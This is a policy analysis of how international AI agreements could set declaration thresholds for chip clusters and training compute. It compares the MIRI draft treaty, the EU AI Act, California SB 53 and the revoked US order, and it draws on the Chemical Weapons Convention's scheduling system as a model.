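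The formula shows what each threshold leaves undeclared. The last column assumes that a cluster exactly at the threshold trains for 90 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Largest undeclared run in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Baker and colleagues ("thousands" of chips, taken as 2,000 to 9,000 H100s) | 2,000 to 9,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
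| US order and proposed rule (10²⁰ operations per second, 16-bit) | about 101,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |

A cluster just below the US threshold could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The order also required companies to report large training runs directly, so it did not rely on the cluster threshold to detect such a run. That arrangement suits a government that can demand records from its own companies and punish them for lying. Countries in an international agreement have less power over each other, so they have more reason to set the cluster threshold low enough to help enforce their rules on training runs.

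### The cost of a low threshold

The number of possible declarations rises quickly as the threshold falls. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each equals one H100, they could form at most about 200 clusters of 100,000 chips, 2,000 clusters of 10,000, or 1.2 million clusters of 17. The real number of small clusters must be far lower, because relatively few facilities house the vast majority of chips, according to Scher and colleagues. But even a small fraction of 1.2 million would be a lot of work for an inspectorate. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

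The MIRI draft would add to this workload because it attaches many duties to a declaration. Inspectors must have physical access to every covered cluster, and the draft suggests they should be able to reach it within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a smaller number of secure facilities. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, since owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. They also suggest subsidised electricity or government purchases to encourage the move. Still, a university department with three H100 servers would lose physical control of them and need permission to move them again.

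A treaty could reduce this burden by separating the duties. Owners of small clusters might only have to file a short annual form, while inspections and relocation would apply only to larger clusters. Scher and colleagues combine the duties because they doubt that anyone can verify how chips are used without physical access. A treaty meant only to inform its members of each other's capacity would not have to verify use.

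Baker and colleagues give another reason for focusing on large clusters. Many verification methods check random samples or rely on approximate measurements. An error of a few percent may be acceptable when inspectors are looking for a run that occupied thousands of chips for months, but the same error could easily conceal the work of 20 chips inside a large data centre. Covering small-scale use would require more precise methods. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of excluding small-scale use, because a frontier model may not need mass deployment to be dangerous.

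### Finding clusters that nobody declared

A state can conceal a small cluster much more easily than a large one. Scher and colleagues give their judgement for several sizes, shown here with the time each cluster would need to reach the draft's two training limits and the date by which their staged timetable would have it registered:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find | Registered by |
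|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Likely relatively easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Below this, perhaps quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Likely challenging | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | No attempt to register | Never |

These ratings are estimates, and nobody has tested them by sending inspectors to look for hidden clusters of each size. An analysis cited by Koopmanschap and Barten gives some support to the upper part of the table. It concluded that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings. At the same ratio of power to chips, a cluster of 16 chips needs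 around 16 kilowatts, comparable to two home chargers for electric cars. It would fit in an ordinary server room, where no satellite could detect it.

Even large sites are hard to locate from public information. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centres, but those it found house only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It looked only for large, visible facilities, so a government with intelligence agencies and inspection rights could probably find more. Records of who owns the chips are much better, but a company may keep its chips in one building or many.

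At the smallest sizes, inspectors would have to rely on documents and human sources. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power monitoring as no help for clusters of 100 or fewer. For international checks on clusters of 16, the methods they still rate as very useful are mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking, black-market monitoring, and whistleblower programmes. Mandatory reports cannot count as independent evidence, because they are what inspectors need to check. Sales records are incomplete too. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and distributors' accounts will not show the real owners of those chips. A cluster run by a few loyal employees might also have no whistleblower.

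Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish chips that exist when an agreement begins from chips made afterwards. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they need to search for hidden capacity only at the start. A low threshold is therefore more credible for future production than for existing stock. Scher and colleagues would also ask states to make "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, so that authorities notice when a buyer assembles a covered cluster from individual chips. They would not require states to register every chip, because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once states have listed their clusters.

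Drafters disagree about what to do if a cluster can be dangerous but too small to detect. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its training limits argued that enforceability should be central. If someone could build superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes one H100 about 27 hours, the commenter reasoned, no agreement could practically stop it, and governments should plan without relying on such a limit. Scher and colleagues accept some of this reasoning. They chose a threshold of 16 partly because lower ones become increasingly infeasible, though they say it might have to drop to 8. The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also includes that possibility.

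A threshold that inspectors cannot fully enforce still has some value, because most companies and universities would obey a domestic law requiring them to register, leaving fewer chips to search for. But declaring every small cluster is a burden, and a state that does so may suspect that its rival has not. For an agreement meant only to make frontier AI development visible, a threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents seems better, because it covers the clusters that can train large models in weeks, and most of these are large enough that outsiders have some chance of finding them. An agreement to halt development at 10²⁴ FLOP needs a lower threshold, since 1,000 H100-equivalents would exceed that limit in 12 days.

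### Lowering the threshold in stages

States could declare the largest clusters first and add smaller ones as inspectors gain experience. In the notes to their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest declaring data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Their appendix has a faster timetable, shown in the table above, which starts with a threshold of 10,000 on the first day and extends to all covered clusters by the second year. For this timetable, they assume that authorities have begun tracking clusters above 1,000 before the agreement takes effect.

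Registering the largest clusters first makes sense because they can reach the training limits soonest and are the hardest to conceal. It would also quickly bring most chips under monitoring, even though most clusters would still be unregistered. This expectation is based on a curve fitted to data on known AI supercomputers, so it would not hold for a country with many unreported medium-sized clusters.

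The staged timetable conflicts with the draft's main text, which gives states 120 days to locate, register and consolidate every covered cluster. If the appendix is right that finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents will take up to two years, states acting in good faith would be in violation for most of that time. Drafters could avoid this by writing the stages into the treaty, with a separate deadline for each range of cluster sizes.

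Staged deadlines also give a dishonest state time to avoid declaring some of its chips. If clusters of 5,000 chips do not have to be declared until the tenth day, their owner has over a week to move some of the chips elsewhere. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could help states hide chips and set up secret data centres. They propose sending inspectors to major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing hardware, but clusters with later deadlines would not have the same protection.

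For precedent they point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect, so the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could agree to ban only what they could check. The treaty set no date for extending the ban underground, and the nuclear powers continued testing there. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. A treaty banning all nuclear tests was adopted in 1996 but has never entered into force. A compute agreement that began with clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents and left later steps to future negotiations could likewise leave smaller clusters undeclared for decades.

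## Which training runs should be declared?

Treaty partners can use a register of clusters to work out how much training a state could do, but not what it has trained. Most drafters therefore add a separate rule for training runs, and nearly all of them use training compute, the run's total FLOP, to determine whether a run must be declared.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do. Measuring capability afterwards is difficult too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, calls model testing an immature science in which rewording the prompts can significantly change the results. A developer does know roughly how many operations a run will take, because it has to set aside the chips in advance. An agreement that forbids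 some runs needs a trigger that works before training, because somebody can copy a dangerous model once it exists.

### Estimating a run before it starts

The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to correct the model.

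DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its developer reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite. Someone who entered all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would move the model to the other side of the EU's threshold. A treaty that adopts the formula should specify which parameters count.

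The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept the hardware calculation used earlier for clusters (chips × speed × utilisation × time). DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main part of training, on H800s with the same nominal speed as an H100. At the 50 percent utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, this gives 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 44 percent more than the first estimate. The two estimates would match if utilisation averaged about 35 percent. Inspectors who received both figures could use each as a rough check on the other.

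### The three limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for those above 10²² FLOP, and sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models.

Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold slightly below the scale of near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-V3. They do not expect models trained below it with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and they want a margin in case algorithms improve. Some existing models exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, since its limits required the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

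The 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training is meant for models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the developers of many had published the weights. Scher and colleagues reason that governments cannot stop people from running these published models but can prevent anyone from modifying them on a large scale. The treaty text also covers new models, because it defines post-training as any training after a model's initial run. Read literally, it would let a developer spend 9 × 10²³ FLOP on the initial training of a new model but no more than 10²³ on refining it.

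The 10²² FLOP threshold is meant to leave hobbyists alone. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s, so nobody is likely to exceed the threshold by accident, and models of this scale have so far appeared harmless. By monitoring runs above the threshold, the treaty's technical body could also see whether algorithms were improving despite the restrictions on research.

Before any training run above 10²² FLOP begins, the state must report it to the technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff examine the data under supervision and may not take copies away. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause.

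This is closer to a licence than to a declaration, and few companies would willingly show their code and data to inspectors from a rival country. An agreement meant only to inform its members could require much less information, perhaps the estimated FLOP, the dates, the cluster and the general type of model.

### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties. These duties have applied since 2 August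 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September 2026 survey of the field, still lists 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force.

The Commission uses a lower figure to decide which models are general-purpose. The model must have taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train and be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft suggested 10²². The Commission raised the figure after concluding that its smallest examples, trained by academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative of the models the law should cover. It now relies on eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which took from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The figure is only an indication.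 A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train falls outside the rules if it can only play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech. The guidelines also do not bind companies or courts.

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on its own duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times what the MIRI draft would allow for modifying the model.

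California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish information about a new model when they release it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. According to LawAI, its final version would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

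The revoked US executive order that set a threshold for clusters also called for companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. No federal rule based on the order remains.

### Thresholds in other draft treaties

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 whose main provision is a worldwide cap on training compute. Scholefield and colleagues give the proposed cap as 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in about 12 days under the MIRI draft's assumptions. In a companion paper, Miotti and Wasil would let a multinational consortium develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the treaty text contains no such exception. An exception would be hard to defend if the cap marks the point where a model may escape human control, since that danger does not depend on who trains the model. Other proposed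 figures range from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and no government has adopted any of these drafts.

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Ban | Private draft |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Report, approval and monitoring | Private draft |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ (existing models) | Ban on further training | Private draft |
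| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban | Private draft |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation (Tolga Bilge) | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train | Private draft |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation (Tolga Bilge) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban | Private draft |
| Robert Trager and others | 10²⁴ | International regulation | Proposal |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | International regulation | Proposal |
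| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Documentation and copyright duties | Non-binding guidance on a law in force |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification and risk management | In force |
| US order, biological models | 10²³ | Report to the government | Revoked |
| US order, all models | 10²⁶ | Report to the government | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publication and incident reports | In force |

Most of the treaty drafts set lower thresholds than the laws because the drafts are meant to stop or supervise development, while legislators wanted to regulate a handful of large companies without burdening the rest of the industry.

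### How many models exceed each threshold

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above 10²⁴. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. These 90 percent confidence intervals assume that the total computing power available for AI will match the paper's projection and that it will be divided among models in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. The paper treats its central figures as a lower bound because the database it uses includes only notable models.

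The number of models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is uncertain because leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use for training. Nobody has a complete list of models at 10²³ FLOP and below. Most of the Commission's eight examples reach 10²³ with fewer than four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so there are probably many hundreds of models at that level.

An inspectorate would receive more declarations than these figures suggest, because they count only finished, publicly known models. A state would also have to declare failed runs, runs whose results a company kept private, and military projects, which the EU's law exempts. Even so, a few hundred declarations a year above 10²⁵ would be manageable. At 10²² the workload could be much larger, which makes that threshold a questionable choice for a treaty that does not ban anything.

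### Which operations count

Two developers can do the same work and report different totals unless the agreement specifies what to count. Number format is the simplest case. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, while the MIRI draft uses the higher of the actual count and the 16-bit equivalent. If a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a run with 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit arithmetic totals 1.2 × 10²⁴ under the MIRI draft and is illegal, while the Commission would record 6 × 10²³. For 8-bit training, the two rules give the same number. The MIRI rule prevents developers from lowering their totals by raising or lowering precision, but it penalises those who use low precision for efficiency.

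The US order covered "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advise the EU to write "operations" instead, which would also match the US wording. Without this change, a developer who trained a model partly in integer arithmetic could argue that the Act did not cover that part of the training.

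Failed and experimental runs are harder to classify. Developers usually test many settings on a small scale before the main run. The Commission's guidelines let them leave out computing that improved the model only through what people learned from it. The MIRI definition of a training run includes large searches for the best settings, if they adjust a model's parameters, but it does not specify whether such a search is one run or hundreds. Adding up runs needs its own rule. There is a good reason for a treaty to require developers to report experiments, at least as a single total for each cluster. Otherwise, inspectors who compare the declared runs with a data centre's capacity would find a gap and could not tell whether it came from research or a hidden run.

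Generated training data can change the total even more. Developers increasingly have a model write many answers, keep the best ones and train on those. The Commission requires them to count all the answers, including those they discard, unless the data is publicly available. In its example a developer generates 100 samples and trains on 10. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it about six, so if the same model does both, each token it learns from costs

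10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter.

A rule that counted only changes to the model's parameters would record 6 of these 26. The Commission uses that narrower count for its 10²³ criterion and the wider one for its 10²⁵ threshold, so a single model can have two official totals.

Reinforcement learning raises the same question, because the model has to generate its attempts at a task. The MIRI draft explicitly counts reinforcement learning as training but does not specify whether the computing used to generate the attempts counts. It should, because it could make up most of the computing in some runs. The Commission's list of exclusions also has gaps, because a developer may leave out the training of separate models that score the attempts, and of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it transfers to a smaller one (distillation). A treaty would cover the parent if its own training exceeded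 the threshold, but the smaller model could be nearly as capable and never be declared.

### Planned and actual compute

A declaration made before a run can only contain an estimate. Under the EU guidelines, a company should estimate the total before the main training begins and notify the Commission if it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. If it does not, the company has to track the actual figure and notify the Commission if that passes the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, so a company that expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may finish at 1.1 × 10²⁵ without having misreported. The MIRI draft requires an estimate but sets no margin. A ban needs a margin more urgently than a reporting rule does, because without one a run that overshoots by 5 percent would be a violation. Drafters could ask for an estimate at the start and a final total within a fixed time after the end. Comparing the two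 would show inspectors how accurate each developer's estimates usually are.

All of these figures come from the developer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported training compute. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use, so some may not know the figure themselves. They can fix that by keeping better records. For states that distrust each other, the lack of an independent check is the more serious problem. The best available substitute may be the declared capacity of the cluster where the run took place.

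### A lower threshold for biological models

The revoked US order set its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one. A model trained on proteins or genomes can become useful with far less computing than a chatbot, and the main worry is that someone could use it to design a dangerous pathogen. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to its developer, which is ten times the biological threshold but one percent of the general one.

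Neither the EU AI Act nor the MIRI draft has a separate compute threshold for biological models. A model that handles only proteins would probably fall outside the Commission's definition of general-purpose AI, because it cannot produce language or images. Under the MIRI draft, the training compute of ESM3, a protein model, would be at about the level where the ban begins, although the technical body could exempt medical technology.

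A special threshold requires a test of the training data, and the order's test was whether the data was "primarily" biological. A large language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could use a tenth of that, 10²⁴ FLOP, to learn as much biology as ESM3 without meeting this test or reaching the general threshold. Drafters could instead count the operations used to train on biological data, but inspectors would then need to know the make-up of the training data, which developers guard closely.

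### Is training compute a good enough measure?

The main defence of training-compute thresholds dates from 2024 and 2025. LawAI argues that compute corresponds to performance, and that developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford such large runs. Some alternatives are harder to measure. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler consider a model's architecture hard to quantify and find no objective measure of data quality. LawAI, whose study Heim co-wrote, recommends using a threshold as a filter for further scrutiny and including a way to update the number.

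The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against such thresholds in 2024. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Thresholds also ignore improvements that developers make when a model is in use.

Defenders of the threshold can answer part of this objection. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer files a report and perhaps contests the classification, which is a small burden. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ban at 10²⁴ than against a duty to declare. But the threshold also misses dangerous models that fall below it, and further scrutiny can't catch them because their developers don't have to report the training runs.

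This second problem has grown since Hooker wrote. In late 2024 OpenAI began releasing models that work through a problem at length before answering, and other companies followed. These models gain ability from computing done after training, which no threshold in the table counts. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a difference of that size would take a model from above the Californian threshold to below the European one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* adds that teaching a model to reason this way can take very little extra training. It cites a report that inference already used about four times as much computing as training, and predicts that inference's share will rise.

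The same trend brings some of this computing back into the total. When developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, the attempts it makes are part of its training, and a rule like the Commission's for generated data would count the computing they use. The computing a finished model uses to answer questions remains uncounted.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold stay harmless. Letting models reason for longer weakens the second condition even if the first holds, and more efficient algorithms weaken both. Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs of a shift toward inference. They think the limits they propose would probably suffice if governments adopted them soon, but warn that a model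 able to cause a catastrophe through inference alone would require more invasive controls.

Regulators and treaty drafters therefore have reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. One group of researchers, whom Ansari cites in the hardware study, recommends raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, which would roughly halve the number of models the forecast expects it to cover in 2028. A treaty meant to catch every dangerous model may need a lower threshold as such models come to require less training compute.

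Drafters could also have states declare inference, for example the total computing they devote to running their largest models, but this would be much harder to check. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use, but rated none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. For an agreement between such states, training compute remains easier to check, even though it is a weaker guide to what a model can do than it was in 2024.

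## How do the chemical weapons schedules decide what is declared?

The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a problem much like the one compute raises. Many chemicals that can become weapons are also used to make plastics, inks and detergents, and no government wanted inspectors in every factory. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into classes and requires states to declare more about some classes than others. It has been in force since 1997, and nearly every country is a member. States send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which also employs the inspectors.

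### Danger and civilian use

The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each, which weigh how dangerous a chemical is against how much industry needs it.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use that armies have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk for other reasons. Sarin and mustard gas are examples. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a "significant risk", often because they are one step away from a weapon, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. For example, thiodiglycol is used in some inks, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals may also have served as weapons, but industry may make them in large quantities. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers use so much of it.

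Negotiators weigh these criteria without a formula for combining them. The schedules determine only what states must report and what inspectors can routinely check. The annex states that the schedules are not a definition of chemical weapons, so the ban does not depend on their being complete. For example, a state that attacks people with chlorine breaks the convention even though chlorine is on no schedule.

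A fourth class covers factories that make "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", meaning almost any identifiable carbon compound that is not on a schedule. The class excludes polymers and sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. Stricter rules apply to plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are found in many chemical weapons. According to the Federal Register (1999), which published the US rules, the purpose is to identify facilities capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. States therefore declare these factories because of what they could make, and the same reason applies to declaring a cluster of AI chips.

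Because the class is so broad, firms make mistakes about what to declare. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), its non-binding guide for governments, describes firms that declared themselves because they "produce" a pesticide when they only mix purchased ingredients. Others counted sulfuric acid, which contains sulfur but no carbon. These misreadings account for a large proportion of the unnecessary inspections in this class.

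### Declare low, inspect higher

The convention's Verification Annex sets the thresholds. In the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* covers Schedule 1, Part VII covers Schedule 2, Part VIII covers Schedule 3, and Part IX covers unscheduled organic chemicals. Unless the table says otherwise, the duty to declare begins when a site exceeds the stated amount in a calendar year.

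| Class | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 1, for protection against chemical weapons | Any amount | Any amount |
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk (the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B, mostly ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
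| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare them. Facilities that make more are open to systematic inspection, and no state may hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total.

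The declaration thresholds in Schedule 2 are exactly a tenth of the inspection thresholds, as the UK government (2025) points out to companies. The annex does not explain the gap, but it has several clear benefits. Filling in a form is much less work than hosting inspectors, so the convention can require it of far more sites. The OPCW also learns about sites before they become large enough to inspect. If a declared plant's planned output will take it over the inspection threshold, its government must report the change at least five days before the extra activity begins. The gap also makes inspection harder to avoid, because the owner of a factory making 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical would have to either report a false figure, which inspectors can later compare with the firm's records, or hide the whole operation.

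The gap also helps the OPCW decide where to send a small number of inspectors. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals together, a state receives at most three inspections a year plus 5 percent of the number of sites it has declared, and never more than 20. A country with 100 declared sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year. The cap of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards, so in a country with 1,000 sites, each site would be inspected at most once every 50 years on average. The UK government (2016) tells firms that inspections check the accuracy of declarations and are meant to deter violations. With so few inspections, deterrence depends on owners being unable to predict which sites will be inspected. The OPCW chooses the sites at random, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site.

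States also report less detail for each successive class. For a Schedule 1 facility, a state provides an equipment inventory and diagrams, and if the facility is new, it does so at least 180 days before opening. For Schedule 2, it reports each plant's capacity, the exact amounts of the chemicals and what they were for. For Schedule 3, it reports output in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. For unscheduled chemicals, it gives the address, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and an output range, and does not have to name the chemicals. Inspections also become lighter. Inspectors can spend 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site after 48 hours' notice, but only 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site after 120 hours' notice.

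Other governments see less than the OPCW does. They can ask for the list of declared sites, with addresses and main activities, but the annex does not entitle them to know how much those sites currently produce. A compute agreement could use the same arrangement for chip counts and training runs, since companies worry most about rival states and firms reading their declarations.

### Plants, years and mixtures

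A threshold in tonnes needs a rule for which plants' output to add together, and over what period. The convention defines a plant as a relatively self-contained building or area, and a plant site as one or more plants in one place under one operational control. Declarations cover the whole site, but the wording leaves some doubt about whether the threshold applies to each plant or to the site's total. Schedule 3 declarations are due for sites with "one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes. If three plants on a site each make 15 tonnes, the site's total exceeds the threshold even though no single plant does. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance applies the threshold to what the site will produce, so a British firm would declare all 45 tonnes.

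Whether a site must be declared can depend on how its plants are counted. The OPCW lists confusion between a plant and a "unit", the equipment inside it, among the most common errors in declarations of unscheduled chemicals. It generally advises treating a building with several sets of equipment as one plant. Suppose a firm makes 120 tonnes of an organic chemical and converts it into 120 tonnes of another. If both steps take place in one plant, only the final product counts, and the site is below the 200-tonne threshold. If the second step takes place in another plant on the same site, both amounts count, and the firm must declare because the total is 240 tonnes. The Commission's rules on AI training data raise a similar difficulty because they count discarded answers towards one threshold but not another.

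The reporting period is normally a calendar year. States report the past year within 90 days of its end, and for Schedules 2 and 3 they also forecast the next year at least 60 days before it starts. Under Schedule 2, a site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years, so a factory that made two tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical in 2024 and none since would still have to file for 2026. Governments also had to declare any site that had made Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for weapons at any time since 1946, however little it made.

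If a Schedule 2 or 3 site disappears from a state's annual declaration, the OPCW cannot tell whether production fell or an official forgot to list it. For unscheduled chemicals, the OPCW assumes that nothing has changed if a state sends no update, so it used to send inspectors to sites that no longer had anything to declare. In 2008 it asked governments to replace the whole list every year, and about 99 percent of these entries are now renewed annually. A register of AI clusters should also require a complete list at each update, with an explicit entry for any cluster that has closed or shrunk.

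Mixtures need their own rule because many products contain a little of a listed chemical. States count only the chemical itself, so 100 tonnes of a mixture with 40 percent triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, counts as 40 tonnes. But they do not have to declare mixtures with 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical. An importer could therefore bring in 1,000 tonnes of a mixture with 30 percent triethanolamine, which contains 300 tonnes of the chemical, and add nothing to the declared total.

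The treaty text allows exemptions for low-concentration mixtures unless the chemical's total weight and ease of recovery pose a risk. The agreed rule for Schedule 2A chemicals reflects both factors. Mixtures containing 1 percent or less of the chemical are exempt, and those containing between 1 and 10 percent are exempt only while the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold. Unscheduled organic chemicals have no low-concentration exemption.

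### National totals

Besides declaring sites, states report national totals. For each Schedule 3 chemical, they give the amounts produced, imported and exported, and for each Schedule 2 chemical they also give the amounts processed and consumed. They break the trade figures down by partner country but do not have to name companies or list individual shipments.

Since 2002, agreed guidelines have excused states from reporting very small national totals. The thresholds are the same as for sites but apply to the whole country's activity (for Schedule 3, the guidelines cover only trade). If forty firms each import one tonne of a Schedule 3 chemical, none of them may have a declarable site, but their government must still report 40 tonnes of imports. If 25 tonnes came from one country, the government can write "<30 tonnes" beside that country's name.

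Under the guidelines, each government chooses how to collect the data. Britain asks organisations for a separate form for each site, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* guidance on national totals, and officials then add up the results. The totals let the OPCW compare one country's exports with another's imports, although the figures often don't match. They also record some information about small users without exposing each one to an international inspectorate.

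### An illustration for AI compute

The following illustrative scheme applies this structure to AI chips. No government has proposed it, and it is not in any of the draft treaties. Its figures are based on the cluster sizes and training thresholds discussed earlier.

| Tier | Which sites | What the state declares | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents, or any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in the past three years or planned for the next | Chips with serial numbers, links and power supply; size, dates and purpose of each large run | Every site |
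| Middle | More than 1,000 and up to 10,000 H100-equivalents | Address, operator, main uses and number of chips | Random, above 3,000 H100-equivalents |
| Bottom | Up to 1,000 H100-equivalents | No individual sites | None |

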